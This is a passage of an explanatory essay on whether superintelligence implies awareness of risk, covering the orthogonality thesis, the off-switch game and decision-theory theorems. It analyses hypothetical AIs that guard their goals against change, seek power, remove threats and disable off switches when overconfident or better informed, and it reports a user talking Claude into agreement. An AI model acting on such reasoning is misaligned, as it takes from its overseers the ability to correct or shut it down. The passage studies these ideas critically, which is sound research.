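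An agent that can't assign sound probabilities to known outcomes does badly on almost every definition of superintelligence. The definitions disagree most about an agent that doesn't allow for outcomes it hasn't listed, because it can go for a long time, or through a great many simple environments, without the omission hurting its performance.

These differences make it easy to change definitions in the middle of an argument. Evidence that a machine outperforms people in nearly every field tested supports calling it superintelligent in Bostrom's 2014 sense, but does not show that it will notice when a project is dangerous. An efficient agent would notice the danger, since it would foresee any mistake a human can foresee. Someone who concludes from this evidence that the machine would never start a dangerous project without noticing the danger has switched from Bostrom's definition to efficiency.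 Müller and Cannon make a similar complaint about the standard argument for existential risk from AI, which they think relies on general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other.

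## Whether knowing one's own ignorance would change an agent's goals

The standard example of a superintelligence with a bad goal is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into them, including people. The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

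Some people argue that a truly intelligent agent would not devote itself entirely to paperclips, because it would understand that there are unknown unknowns and that it may have missed something important. If they are right, a superintelligence can't keep an arbitrary goal. That would also be a problem for researchers who hope to make AI safe by giving it a good goal, because the AI might abandon that goal just as readily.

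In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a thought experiment. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so it could make them at least as well as an agent that did it for the money.

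Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a version of the same article, also explains how this could be false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it was too poor at reflection to notice that they are pointless. An agent that made paperclips for pay would not need this defect, so it could become far more intelligent. So the question is whether an agent must be unaware of its own ignorance to keep a goal like making paperclips.

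Another argument for the thesis is that if people could build a general-purpose planner, which accepts any goal and returns a good plan, they could presumably give it a bad goal as easily as a good one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes a list of claims that anyone who denies the thesis would have to accept, including that such planners are impossible. But the post objects that the list refutes only the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by humans would share a small set of goals. Someone could accept that paperclip-making planners are possible and still think that most superintelligences would outgrow such goals.

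### From unknown unknowns to power

Donatas Lučiūnas, who wrote *Alignment is not intelligent*, argues that they all would. His argument there and in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, another forum post, has roughly five steps:

1. The future is unpredictable, and an intelligent agent knows that it doesn't know what it doesn't know.
2. Something it has not discovered may therefore matter, and its own final goal may have changed by the time its actions take effect.
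3. An agent that is aware of these possibilities and ignores them is not really intelligent.
4. The agent should therefore prepare for any goal it might come to have, instead of serving only its present one.
5. Power gives an agent more options whatever its goal turns out to be, so the agent will seek power.

He concludes that intelligence and goals are linked, because every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up seeking power. Such a link would not ease the worry that a superintelligence could cause great harm by pursuing a goal like making paperclips.

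Lučiūnas's everyday examples are persuasive. An airline passenger offered a free checked bag should accept it even if she doesn't need it now, because her plans might change. A traveller who finds a mysterious object has a reason to give it some of the limited space in her backpack, because she may learn what it is good for. Lučiūnas suggests sorting things into valuable, not valuable and unknown, instead of treating everything without a known value as worthless. This is good advice, and ordinary decision theory supports it for the same reason that an unsure agent should use some resources to test Plan B. However, the traveller keeps the object because it might help with something she already cares about, such as getting home safely. Lučiūnas sees no reason to restrict the advice to means, and thinks it applies to final goals as well.

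He also published a conversation in which the AI model Claude objected to his argument at first but later said it was convinced. This is weak evidence because, as one commenter said, a persistent user can get a language model to agree with many things. A LessWrong user called Gerardus Mercator pointed out that Claude and Lučiūnas had made a reasonable case that anything intelligent has some goal, but that Claude then concluded, without further argument, that the goal must be maximum power. Another commenter noted that the conversation's starting point, an intelligence with no goal, is outside the thesis, which is only that an intelligent agent could have any particular goal.

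### The cup-making agent

Lučiūnas's test case avoids that problem by giving the agent a goal. A superintelligent agent wants to make cups, but it knows that at midnight on New Year's Eve its final goal will change to making paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory, which takes six hours to produce its first paperclips. The question is when it should start the factory.

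Lučiūnas thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory before midnight, because it already knows what it is going to want. A commenter answered that the agent wouldn't care, since every starting time leads to the same number of cups. An agent coded to pick the option with the most cups and break ties at random would pick a starting time at random. At midnight, someone would replace that code with code for paperclips, and the agent would then start the factory if it was not already running.

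Because of this tie, the agent might start early by accident, which makes the example hard to interpret. Austin Long, another LessWrong user, suggested breaking the tie by making the agent give up a few cups to start the factory early. Suppose the agent can make 1,000 cups by midnight, or 997 if it starts the factory early, and the factory makes 1,000 paperclips an hour once running.

| Factory started at | Cups made by midnight | Paperclips made by 06:00 on New Year's Day |
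|---|---|---|
| 18:00 on New Year's Eve | 997 | 6,000 |
| Midnight | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent that wants only cups will not start the factory at 18:00, because 1,000 cups are better than 997 and the paperclips are worth nothing to it. After midnight it will want the 6,000 paperclips it could have had, but by then it is too late. Long adds that the agent would make the change of goal less likely if it could, because it could then expect more cups.

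Some replies to *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describe a different agent, whose single, unchanging goal is to make cups until New Year and paperclips afterwards. One commenter said that this agent simply has a production schedule to carry out. It starts the factory at 18:00 as long as it values one cup at less than 2,000 paperclips. Either the goal really changes at midnight, in which case the cup-maker has no reason to prepare, or the agent cared about the later paperclips all along, in which case preparing serves the goal it already has.

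Lučiūnas answered by comparing four outcomes for a paperclip maximiser that will soon want happiness instead. The agent could want either paperclips or happiness, and have either paperclips or happiness. He thinks an intelligent agent would work towards both of the outcomes in which it has what it wants at the time. But a paperclip maximiser ranks the outcomes by the number of paperclips. Only an agent whose goal is to have its wants satisfied, whatever they are, would rank those two outcomes highest.

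Most people do have something like that goal, which may be why the argument is tempting. One commenter imagined someone who hates chocolate but knows they will love it tomorrow. This person might well buy some today, because they want to enjoy their food tomorrow as well as today. The commenter then imagined a kind person with a 1% inherited risk of turning into a violent psychopath who enjoys torturing people. This person would avoid collecting information about their friends' weaknesses, even though it might become useful to them, and would tell their friends to be suspicious of them if they changed. Lučiūnas replied that it would be reasonable to try to stop yourself but also to order some torture equipment in case you failed.

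Intelligence does not seem to require ordering the equipment. The kind person knows that their goal may change, estimates the probability well, and takes it into account when choosing what to do. They work against their future goal because they understand the risk. An agent can therefore accept that ignoring a possible change of goal is unintelligent and still deny that it should prepare to serve the new goal.

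Lučiūnas objected that an agent that counts only cups isn't really intelligent, because a smarter one would notice that other things might be much more important than cups. But an agent that wants only cups would take "more important" to mean "more important for making cups". A commenter replied that people easily attribute human traits to machines, and that a generally intelligent system won't necessarily examine its own algorithm and decide it is wrong.

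### Why the agent might seek power anyway

Long also considered an agent that can't predict its new goal. It would have no reason to build a paperclip factory, because the new goal could just as easily be to minimise paperclips. This reasoning is weaker when applied to power, which is useful for both making and destroying paperclips. Gathering power would be sensible if the agent cared about whatever it will want in future, but the argument fails because it wrongly assumes that the agent does care.

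An agent may still want power for the sake of its present goal. *AGI is impossible to control*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium site, argues that an AI doesn't know what it doesn't know, so there might be threats it doesn't know about, so it must find and eliminate threats. In a comment, Kristijonas Čyras called the last step a non sequitur, but observed that it essentially matches the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. The step makes more sense once the agent has a goal. A paperclip maximiser that allows for unknown threats has a reason to build spare factories, stockpile energy and defend itself, because any of those threats might stop it from making paperclips.

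Similarly, commenters in *I reject the notion that one can factorize intelligence from goals* discuss the view that a general intelligence must also care about the future, planning and existential risk. One reply is that a paperclip maximiser would care about all of these as means to making more paperclips.

This doesn't mean that it would do nothing but protect itself. On one version of the argument, the agent should deal with every known and unknown threat before it makes any paperclips, which means that it will probably never make one. Mercator answered by writing down a possible goal for the agent:

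u(S) = ∫₀^∞ E[paperclips existing at time *t* | S] d*t*

Here S is the agent's strategy, E stands for the expected number of paperclips, and the integral adds up that number over all future time. If the agent does nothing but protect itself forever, no paperclips exist and u is 0. If it makes one paperclip first and then protects itself, u is *p* × *x*, where *p* is the probability that it succeeds in making the paperclip and *x* is the paperclip's expected lifetime. For example, a 90% chance of a paperclip that lasts 100 years gives a score of 90. Making the paperclip might slightly shorten the agent's life, but u depends only on paperclips.

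Mercator's calculation rules out protecting itself for ever, but still allows it to do so for a very long time. An agent that expected to make far more paperclips later might spend a million years gathering resources first. It would still be a paperclip maximiser, but the effect on people in its way would be much the same as if it protected itself for ever.

Mercator separates two rules that an agent might adopt once it realises it could be missing something. It might keep looking for useful things that are not on its list, or it might stop protecting its final goal from change. Looking for useful things serves the goal, and Mercator thinks it prudent. Leaving the goal unprotected usually works against it, so the agent's ignorance is no reason to do so.

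### Why insight should stop short of the goal

Müller and Cannon also object to combining superintelligence with arbitrary goals, but their argument concerns the agent's current goal rather than goals it might have later. They ask why an agent intelligent enough to understand everything else would not also examine that goal.

"Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?" reconstructs the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The paper accepts both premises, but in different senses of "intelligence". On its account, AI would need general intelligence, which includes reflecting on goals, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis holds only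 for instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people do revise their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think that there are better things to do. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to explain how the AI becomes dangerous. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply, which they call widening the frame. They illustrate this with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may realise that it is better to lose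 a battle in order to win the war.

An agent must also widen its frame to think of possibilities missing from its list, so Müller and Cannon's question applies directly to an agent that understands unknown unknowns. If it can discover dangers it had never considered, why couldn't it discover new reasons in the same way?

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, much more capable version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But these people apparently don't expect it to realise that killing everyone is bad, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think the line between what it would and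 wouldn't realise "seems to be arbitrary".

They connect their concern with what the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called the "singularity paradox" in 2012, the fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense. The risk-blind agent is one form of the paradox, since it is brilliant at most things but lacks a sense of danger that many people have. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, could know that its makers never meant it to turn them into paperclips, and do it anyway because it doesn't care what they meant. The paradox is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a superintelligence would lack common sense than to doubt that it would be indifferent to its makers' intentions.

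### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that the line is not arbitrary. A thought can be accessible to an agent in two senses. The agent may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or able to conclude that it is. A superintelligent Go player can consider anything that people can, including whether it is wrong to kill. But greater intelligence can make a false conclusion less accessible. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

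Häggström says the Go player's conclusion about the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, would depend on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, because killing everyone makes no difference to the agent's utility when the number of wins is held equal.

Müller and Cannon would probably not accept this reading, since they were asking whether the agent would see beyond Go. But Häggström also considers readings that don't depend on the agent's goal. Suppose the claim means that killing everyone reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. The agent can conclude that this is true and still carry on, because it cares about Go and not about pleasure or suffering. This seems the better reply, because Häggström can grant the agent every factual insight on Müller and Cannon's list and deny only that the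 insight would motivate the agent.

Häggström also explains why an agent that did reflect on its goal would usually keep it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping the paperclip goal will nearly always lead to more.

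A paperclip maximiser can, however, have reason to change its goal when other agents are involved. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the maximiser's code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as large as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser gives up its goal because that yields the most paperclips. A superintelligence could thus change its final goal after careful thought, but it would do so to serve the old one.

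The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is better by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than just making paperclips. He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is what is in dispute.

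The assumption would fail if what Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true. The Tall Order claims that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström is sceptical but thinks the combination deserves a probability above zero, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe without removing it. For example, suppose the risk is 30% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. If the Tall Order has a 20% chance of being true, the overall risk is 0.8 × 30% = 24%. Even this may be too optimistic, because objective morality might not favour human survival. If only the total amount of pleasure mattered morally, a moral superintelligence might convert human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

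The Tall Order also shows a gap in Lučiūnas's argument. He is right that people assume without proof that there are no objective values, and a superintelligence that understood its own ignorance would presumably not rule them out. But if a paperclip maximiser gave objective values a 20% chance of existing, it would have a reason to look for them only if it already cared about them, if finding them would help it make paperclips, or if moral knowledge motivates any agent that has it. Philosophers have long disagreed about the last possibility. Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral motivation, and Hume denied it. An agent could understand unknown unknowns perfectly and still not know whether Kant or Hume was right.

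Häggström's reply also leaves open how common such agents would be. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* distinguishes the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible from the claim that realistic training and competition would produce one. A commenter similarly told Lučiūnas that a newly created intelligence might have any goal, but that if many of them competed for resources, those with obviously suicidal goals would not last. This could make some goals rare, but the survivors need not be friendly. *No Strong Orthogonality* suggests that if competition favours any ultimate goal, it is intelligence itself and not human morality.

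### An agent that doesn't know its own goal

The cup-maker and the paperclip maximiser know exactly what they want, but designers could instead give an agent a goal that refers to something it has yet to find out. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s, is given the values of the time and permits slavery. If its goal had instead referred to something it could discover, such as what is really good for people, it might have changed its mind about slavery by reasoning and investigating, without changing the goal itself.

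*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple agent of this kind in a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and aims to do what is best by the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. In the 2016 preprint, the robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

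Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Suppose also that switching off is worth 0, that waiting costs nothing, and that the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly. The options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

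The robot does best by waiting, because the human will stop the action exactly when it is harmful. If the human uses the switch, that is evidence that the action would have been bad by the robot's own standard.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whichever kind of action it is, waiting is worth

0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7,

which is still much better than acting at once. Now suppose the robot is overconfident and thinks there is a 98% chance that the action is good. By its own estimate, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth only 8.78, so it bypasses the human. If the true chance is still 70%, this costs the human an average of 4.7. The robot has the right goal and does harm because it misjudges its own reliability.

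Later work confirms that the result depends on such details. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says the original's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors are usually unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it.

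The most troubling result about superintelligence comes from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which the human and the AI may each have information the other lacks. If the AI observes everything the human observes, it has no incentive to defer. In the example above, waiting was better only because the human knew something the robot didn't. An AI with better information than any person might correctly conclude that it has little to learn from the human's decision to switch it off or not. Simple fixes, such as giving the human more information or the AI less, can backfire.

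Designers may also be able to make an AI accept shutdown without making it uncertain about its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences, which has no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time.

The robot in the off-switch game defers because its goal is to serve someone else's preferences and it knows it may be wrong about them. A paperclip maximiser could be just as well calibrated. It might wait when a person reached for the switch, if it thought the person had noticed a danger to its factories. But it would disable the switch if it could do so safely and expected a shutdown to reduce its paperclip output.

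## Theorems on the uncertainty that competent action requires

A paperclip maximiser that misjudged its chances would tend to make fewer paperclips, so even an agent that cares only about paperclips has a reason to judge risks accurately. Several mathematical results go further and show what an agent must do, or must have learned, if it performs well. They assume different kinds of good performance (accurate forecasts, consistent choices, success at many tasks), and how much they prove about risk depends on which kind they assume.

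### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule grades a forecaster on the probability they stated and what then happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something other than their real opinion, and strictly proper if they always expect a worse one. The idea goes back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who later defined the ultraintelligent machine.

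Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln(*x*), where *x* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the true chance of rain is 80% and the forecaster says 80%, the average penalty is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50.

The average penalty for forecasting a 99% chance of rain is 0.93, because the penalty on dry days rises from 1.6 to 4.6. At 100% the average penalty is infinite, since a day will eventually be dry.

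In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) compare this rule with two others. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Misclassification error is 0 if the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, 1 if it was on the wrong side, and 0.5 if it was exactly 50%. The table gives the average penalty when the true chance of rain is 80%.

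| Stated chance of rain | Logarithmic | Brier | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.93 | 0.196 | 0.20 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.200 | 0.20 |

Misclassification error is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecaster who is always certain does as well as one who knows the true chance. An exam that counts only right answers has the same flaw, and a machine could get top marks without being able to estimate how reliable its answers are. The Brier score penalises false certainty, but only by 0.04 in this example. How much an agent loses by being overconfident therefore depends heavily on how its environment penalises mistakes.

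For any strictly proper rule, Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that the average penalty splits into three parts:

penalty = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is how unpredictable the event is for someone who knows only how often it happens. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is unlikely. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster and positive otherwise. A miscalibrated forecaster could always improve their score by replacing each probability they state with how often the event has happened when they stated it in the past. So if excellent prediction means getting the best possible score from the information one has, it requires calibration.

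Predicting better than people is a weaker achievement and does not imply calibration. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier penalty of 0.25. A better-informed forecaster can tell the days with a 90% chance of rain from those with a 10% chance, but overconfidently says 100% and 0%. Their penalty is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.10, far lower than the calibrated forecaster's, and becoming calibrated would reduce it only to 0.09. Bröcker notes that a score can rank miscalibrated forecasters either way, because good resolution can outweigh poor reliability.

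Something similar can happen with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system they describe as world-leading. It rained on only 12.5% of the days when the forecast chance of rain was between about 17% and 38%, and on 48% of the days when it was between about 40% and 81%. These frequencies are rough because there were so few forecasts, but they suggest that even a leading system can be overconfident about rain.

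With good enough information, a poorly calibrated agent might therefore still forecast far better than people and pass Bostrom's 2014 test. But it would fail Arbital's test of efficiency once people could see its record.

### Probabilities inferred from choices

Scoring rules apply to agents that state probabilities. An agent that builds factories may never state any, but its choices might still reveal them. Leonard Savage used scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability, a person's own degree of belief (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025). His better-known theorem, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), uses choices instead. People often confuse it with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's earlier theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

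Von Neumann and Morgenstern consider an agent that ranks lotteries, each of which lists some outcomes and their chances. They assume that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that if it prefers A to B and B to C then it prefers A to C, and that small changes in the chances don't abruptly change its ranking. They also assume that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which of the two it prefers. If all this holds, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

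*Day 2*, a set of lecture slides on such theorems, gives the example of a diner who prefers a guaranteed vegan curry to a 50–50 gamble between a lobster platter and going hungry. If lobster has a utility of 1 and hunger 0, the curry has a utility above 0.5. This preference shows how much the diner likes curry, but not whether the diner needs probabilities, because the 50–50 chance was part of the offer.

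Savage's agent isn't given any probabilities. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which might be rotten. The cook ranks acts, such as breaking the egg straight into the bowl or into a saucer first, and the result of each depends on whether the egg is good. Savage showed that if the ranking meets his conditions, the cook chooses as if maximising average utility, with exactly one probability for every event. The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem violate one of these conditions.

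The probability comes from comparing bets. Suppose the cook thinks all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses are equally likely. If the cook would rather bet on the egg being good than on any 921 of these sequences, but would rather bet on 922 of them than on the egg, the cook's probability that the egg is good is between 0.899 and 0.901. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a simpler method, which is to find a lottery that the agent considers exactly as attractive as a bet on the event. If the cook values a 90% chance of a prize exactly as much as a bet that pays the same prize when the egg is good, the cook's probability is 90%. However, this method relies on lotteries with known chances, which Savage did without.

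Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given and derive utilities, while Savage derives both. According to Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, economists distinguish expected utility theory, for choices under risk, from subjective expected utility theory, for choices under uncertainty. Popular accounts are less careful. abramdemski, in *VNM Theorem*, summarizes the older result as "rational decision making is best-average-case decision making", although its gambles already have probabilities attached. Another LessWrong post, *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, notes that people there usually justify talk of expected utility with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which assumes that the agent already measures its beliefs with probabilities. Citing this theorem to show that a superintelligence must attach probabilities to outcomes is therefore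 circular.

Savage's theorem doesn't prove this about a superintelligence either, because it assumes that an agent is consistent, not that it succeeds. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces part of his theory to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defined probabilities as betting odds and showed that odds are coherent only if they obey the laws of probability. For example, somebody who pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 40 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, is incoherent because they spend $1.10 to receive $1 whatever happens. But a cook who is nearly certain that every egg is fresh when half are rotten can still be coherent, and so can the agent that put Plan B's failure rate at 2% when it was really 5%.

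An agent can also choose as if it had probabilities without having them. *Day 2* calls the assumption that rules this out the "Reality Condition". For example, an agent might rate its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, combine the ratings with the stakes by some unusual rule, and make exactly the choices that Savage's theorem describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that the probabilities in the theorem might not be the agent's actual beliefs, but suggests that they are probably the best explanation of its choices. This seems reasonable for an agent that makes a wide range of good choices, since it would be a strange coincidence if its beliefs had nothing to do with them.

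### Whether one probability per outcome is enough

Not everyone accepts that a rational agent needs exactly one probability for each event. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved a rival theorem in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). They use conditions that are weaker than Savage's in one respect, but also assume that the agent likes to hedge when it doesn't know the chances. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it had a set of probability distributions and judged each act by its worst average result across the set.

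In Ellsberg's urn, 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, so the set might include every possible proportion. The worst average payoff is then $33.33 for a $100 bet on red and $0 for the same bet on black, so the agent prefers red. For a bet on "red or yellow" the worst average is $33.33, and for "black or yellow" it is $66.67, so the agent prefers "black or yellow". No single probability can explain both choices, but the agent makes them by following a definite rule.

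However, an agent that follows this rule may pay to avoid free information. Suppose it holds the bet on black or yellow, and somebody offers to tell it whether the ball is yellow and then let it switch to red or yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay. If the ball isn't yellow, and the agent updates every distribution in its set, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 while the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the agent will switch. It can foresee that accepting the offer amounts to holding the bet on red or yellow, which it values at $33.33 instead of $66.67, so it would pay up to $33.33 not to be told. An agent with a single probability for each event never pays to avoid information that it is free to ignore. Defenders of using sets of distributions can answer that a sensible agent would stick to its original plan, or that it should update its set in another way.

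The cautious rule performs better in some worlds than in others. If an agent thinks only that Plan B's failure rate is somewhere between 0% and 10%, Plan B's worst-case average is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, so the agent takes Plan A. On average, Plan A then yields 2.7 less than Plan B if the true rate is 2%, and 6.5 more if it is 10%.

An agent can notice that an estimate is poorly grounded without using a set of distributions. The earlier agent that saw a reason to test Plan B assigned a single probability to each possibility. A set also lets an agent represent having no good basis for those probabilities. The worst-case rule seems to be partly a matter of risk attitude, because another agent could have the same set and judge acts by something other than the worst case.

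### What success at long tasks requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned if it does well at many tasks. They don't assume that its preferences are rational.

According to the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that a device that always does the same thing could count as a model under the theorem's definition, so they use a stricter one. They assume a world with a finite number of states, where P is the fixed chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A world model is a set of estimates of P with limited error. They also assume that the agent can always see the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other.

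The goals are sequences of steps, or choices between sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The number of steps in a goal is its depth, *n*. The robot counts as competent if, for every goal up to a certain depth, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, the robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

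The proof extracts the robot's world model from its choices. Suppose one repair step works 80% of the time, and someone gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can commit to at most *r* successes in ten attempts, or to more than *r*. When *r* is 7, the chance of more than 7 successes is 68%, so the best robot commits to more than 7. When *r* is 8, the chance of more than 8 is only 38%, so the best robot commits to at most 8. An observer who sees the robot switch between *r* = 7 and *r* = 8 can infer that the step works about 80% of the time.

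If the robot is merely competent, its switching point is less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of P is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is 0.063 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0063 for goals of depth 10,001. Even a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a model accurate to within 0.018 if it maintains that rate on every goal up to depth 10,001. An agent that maintains its success rate on long tasks must therefore have accurate probabilities, the first of the four abilities that make up an understanding of risk.

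The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action leads to disaster one time in a thousand, the same formula with δ = 0.2 and depth 101 allows an error of 0.005, five times the true chance, so the agent could estimate the chance as zero and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn some rare transitions. The guarantee is even less useful for catastrophes because they measure success only by whether the agent reached its goal, so destroying the factory counts as no worse than failing to fix one machine. When a failure can cost 10,000, as in the earlier example, the agent has a reason to learn about rare disasters that the theorem doesn't take into account.

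Agents that care only about the next step don't need a world model. If one repair works 90% of the time and another 60%, a robot needs to know only which is more likely to work. It would make the same choice if the chances were 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals even though its choices reveal nothing about P.

They also tested an agent that didn't meet their standard. It learned from random movements in a simulated world of 20 states and five actions. However much it trained, it failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. Its choices still revealed the true chances with a small average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance might be enough.

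### Nayebi's betting argument

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the theorem for average performance. This version also allows the agent to choose at random, as many trained systems do.

The argument starts with a single bet. An agent chooses between two options, L and R, exactly one of which will win. L wins with probability *u* and R with probability 1 − *u*. Nayebi defines three quantities:

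- *m* = |*u* − 1/2| is the margin, or how far the bet is from a coin flip.
- *w* is the probability that the agent picks the worse option.
- δ is the regret, the proportion by which the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

The better option wins with probability 1/2 + *m* and the worse one with probability 1/2 − *m*. Each time the agent picks the worse option it loses 2*m* of its chance of winning, so on average it loses 2*mw*. Dividing this by the best possible chance, 1/2 + *m*, gives

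δ = *w* · 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

We can check this with two bets that win with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and an agent that takes the wrong one 20% of the time. The agent wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but would win with probability 0.8 if it always took the right bet. Its regret is 1 − 0.68/0.8 = 0.15. The margin is 0.3, so the formula also gives 0.2 × 1.2/1.6 = 0.15.

The identity shows that an agent with low regret can't often be wrong about bets that are far from a coin flip. For bets with a margin of at least γ, *w* is at most δ/*c*(γ), where *c*(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). For γ = 0.25, *c*(γ) is 2/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 on such a bet picks the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time. Low regret implies much less about close bets. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent that is wrong every time has a regret of only about 0.04.

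The next step is to turn bets into a world model. As in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent commits to "at most *k*" or "more than *k*" successes in *n* attempts, and then has to make the attempts. Nayebi offers this choice for every *k* from 0 to *n* and for every combination of state, action and next state. For each combination, the estimate of P is the sum over *k* of the probabilities that the agent chooses "more than *k*", minus a half, all divided by *n*. For the repair step that works 80% of the time, a perfect agent facing ten attempts chooses "more than *k*" for the eight values from 0 to 7. The estimate is (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75, which is close to 0.8 and would get closer with more attempts.

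An imperfect agent makes mistakes around its switching point. Few values of *k* give close bets, because the number of successes in many attempts rarely strays far from its average. On all other values, the identity limits how often the agent can be wrong. Combining the two gives a bound on the average error of the estimates:

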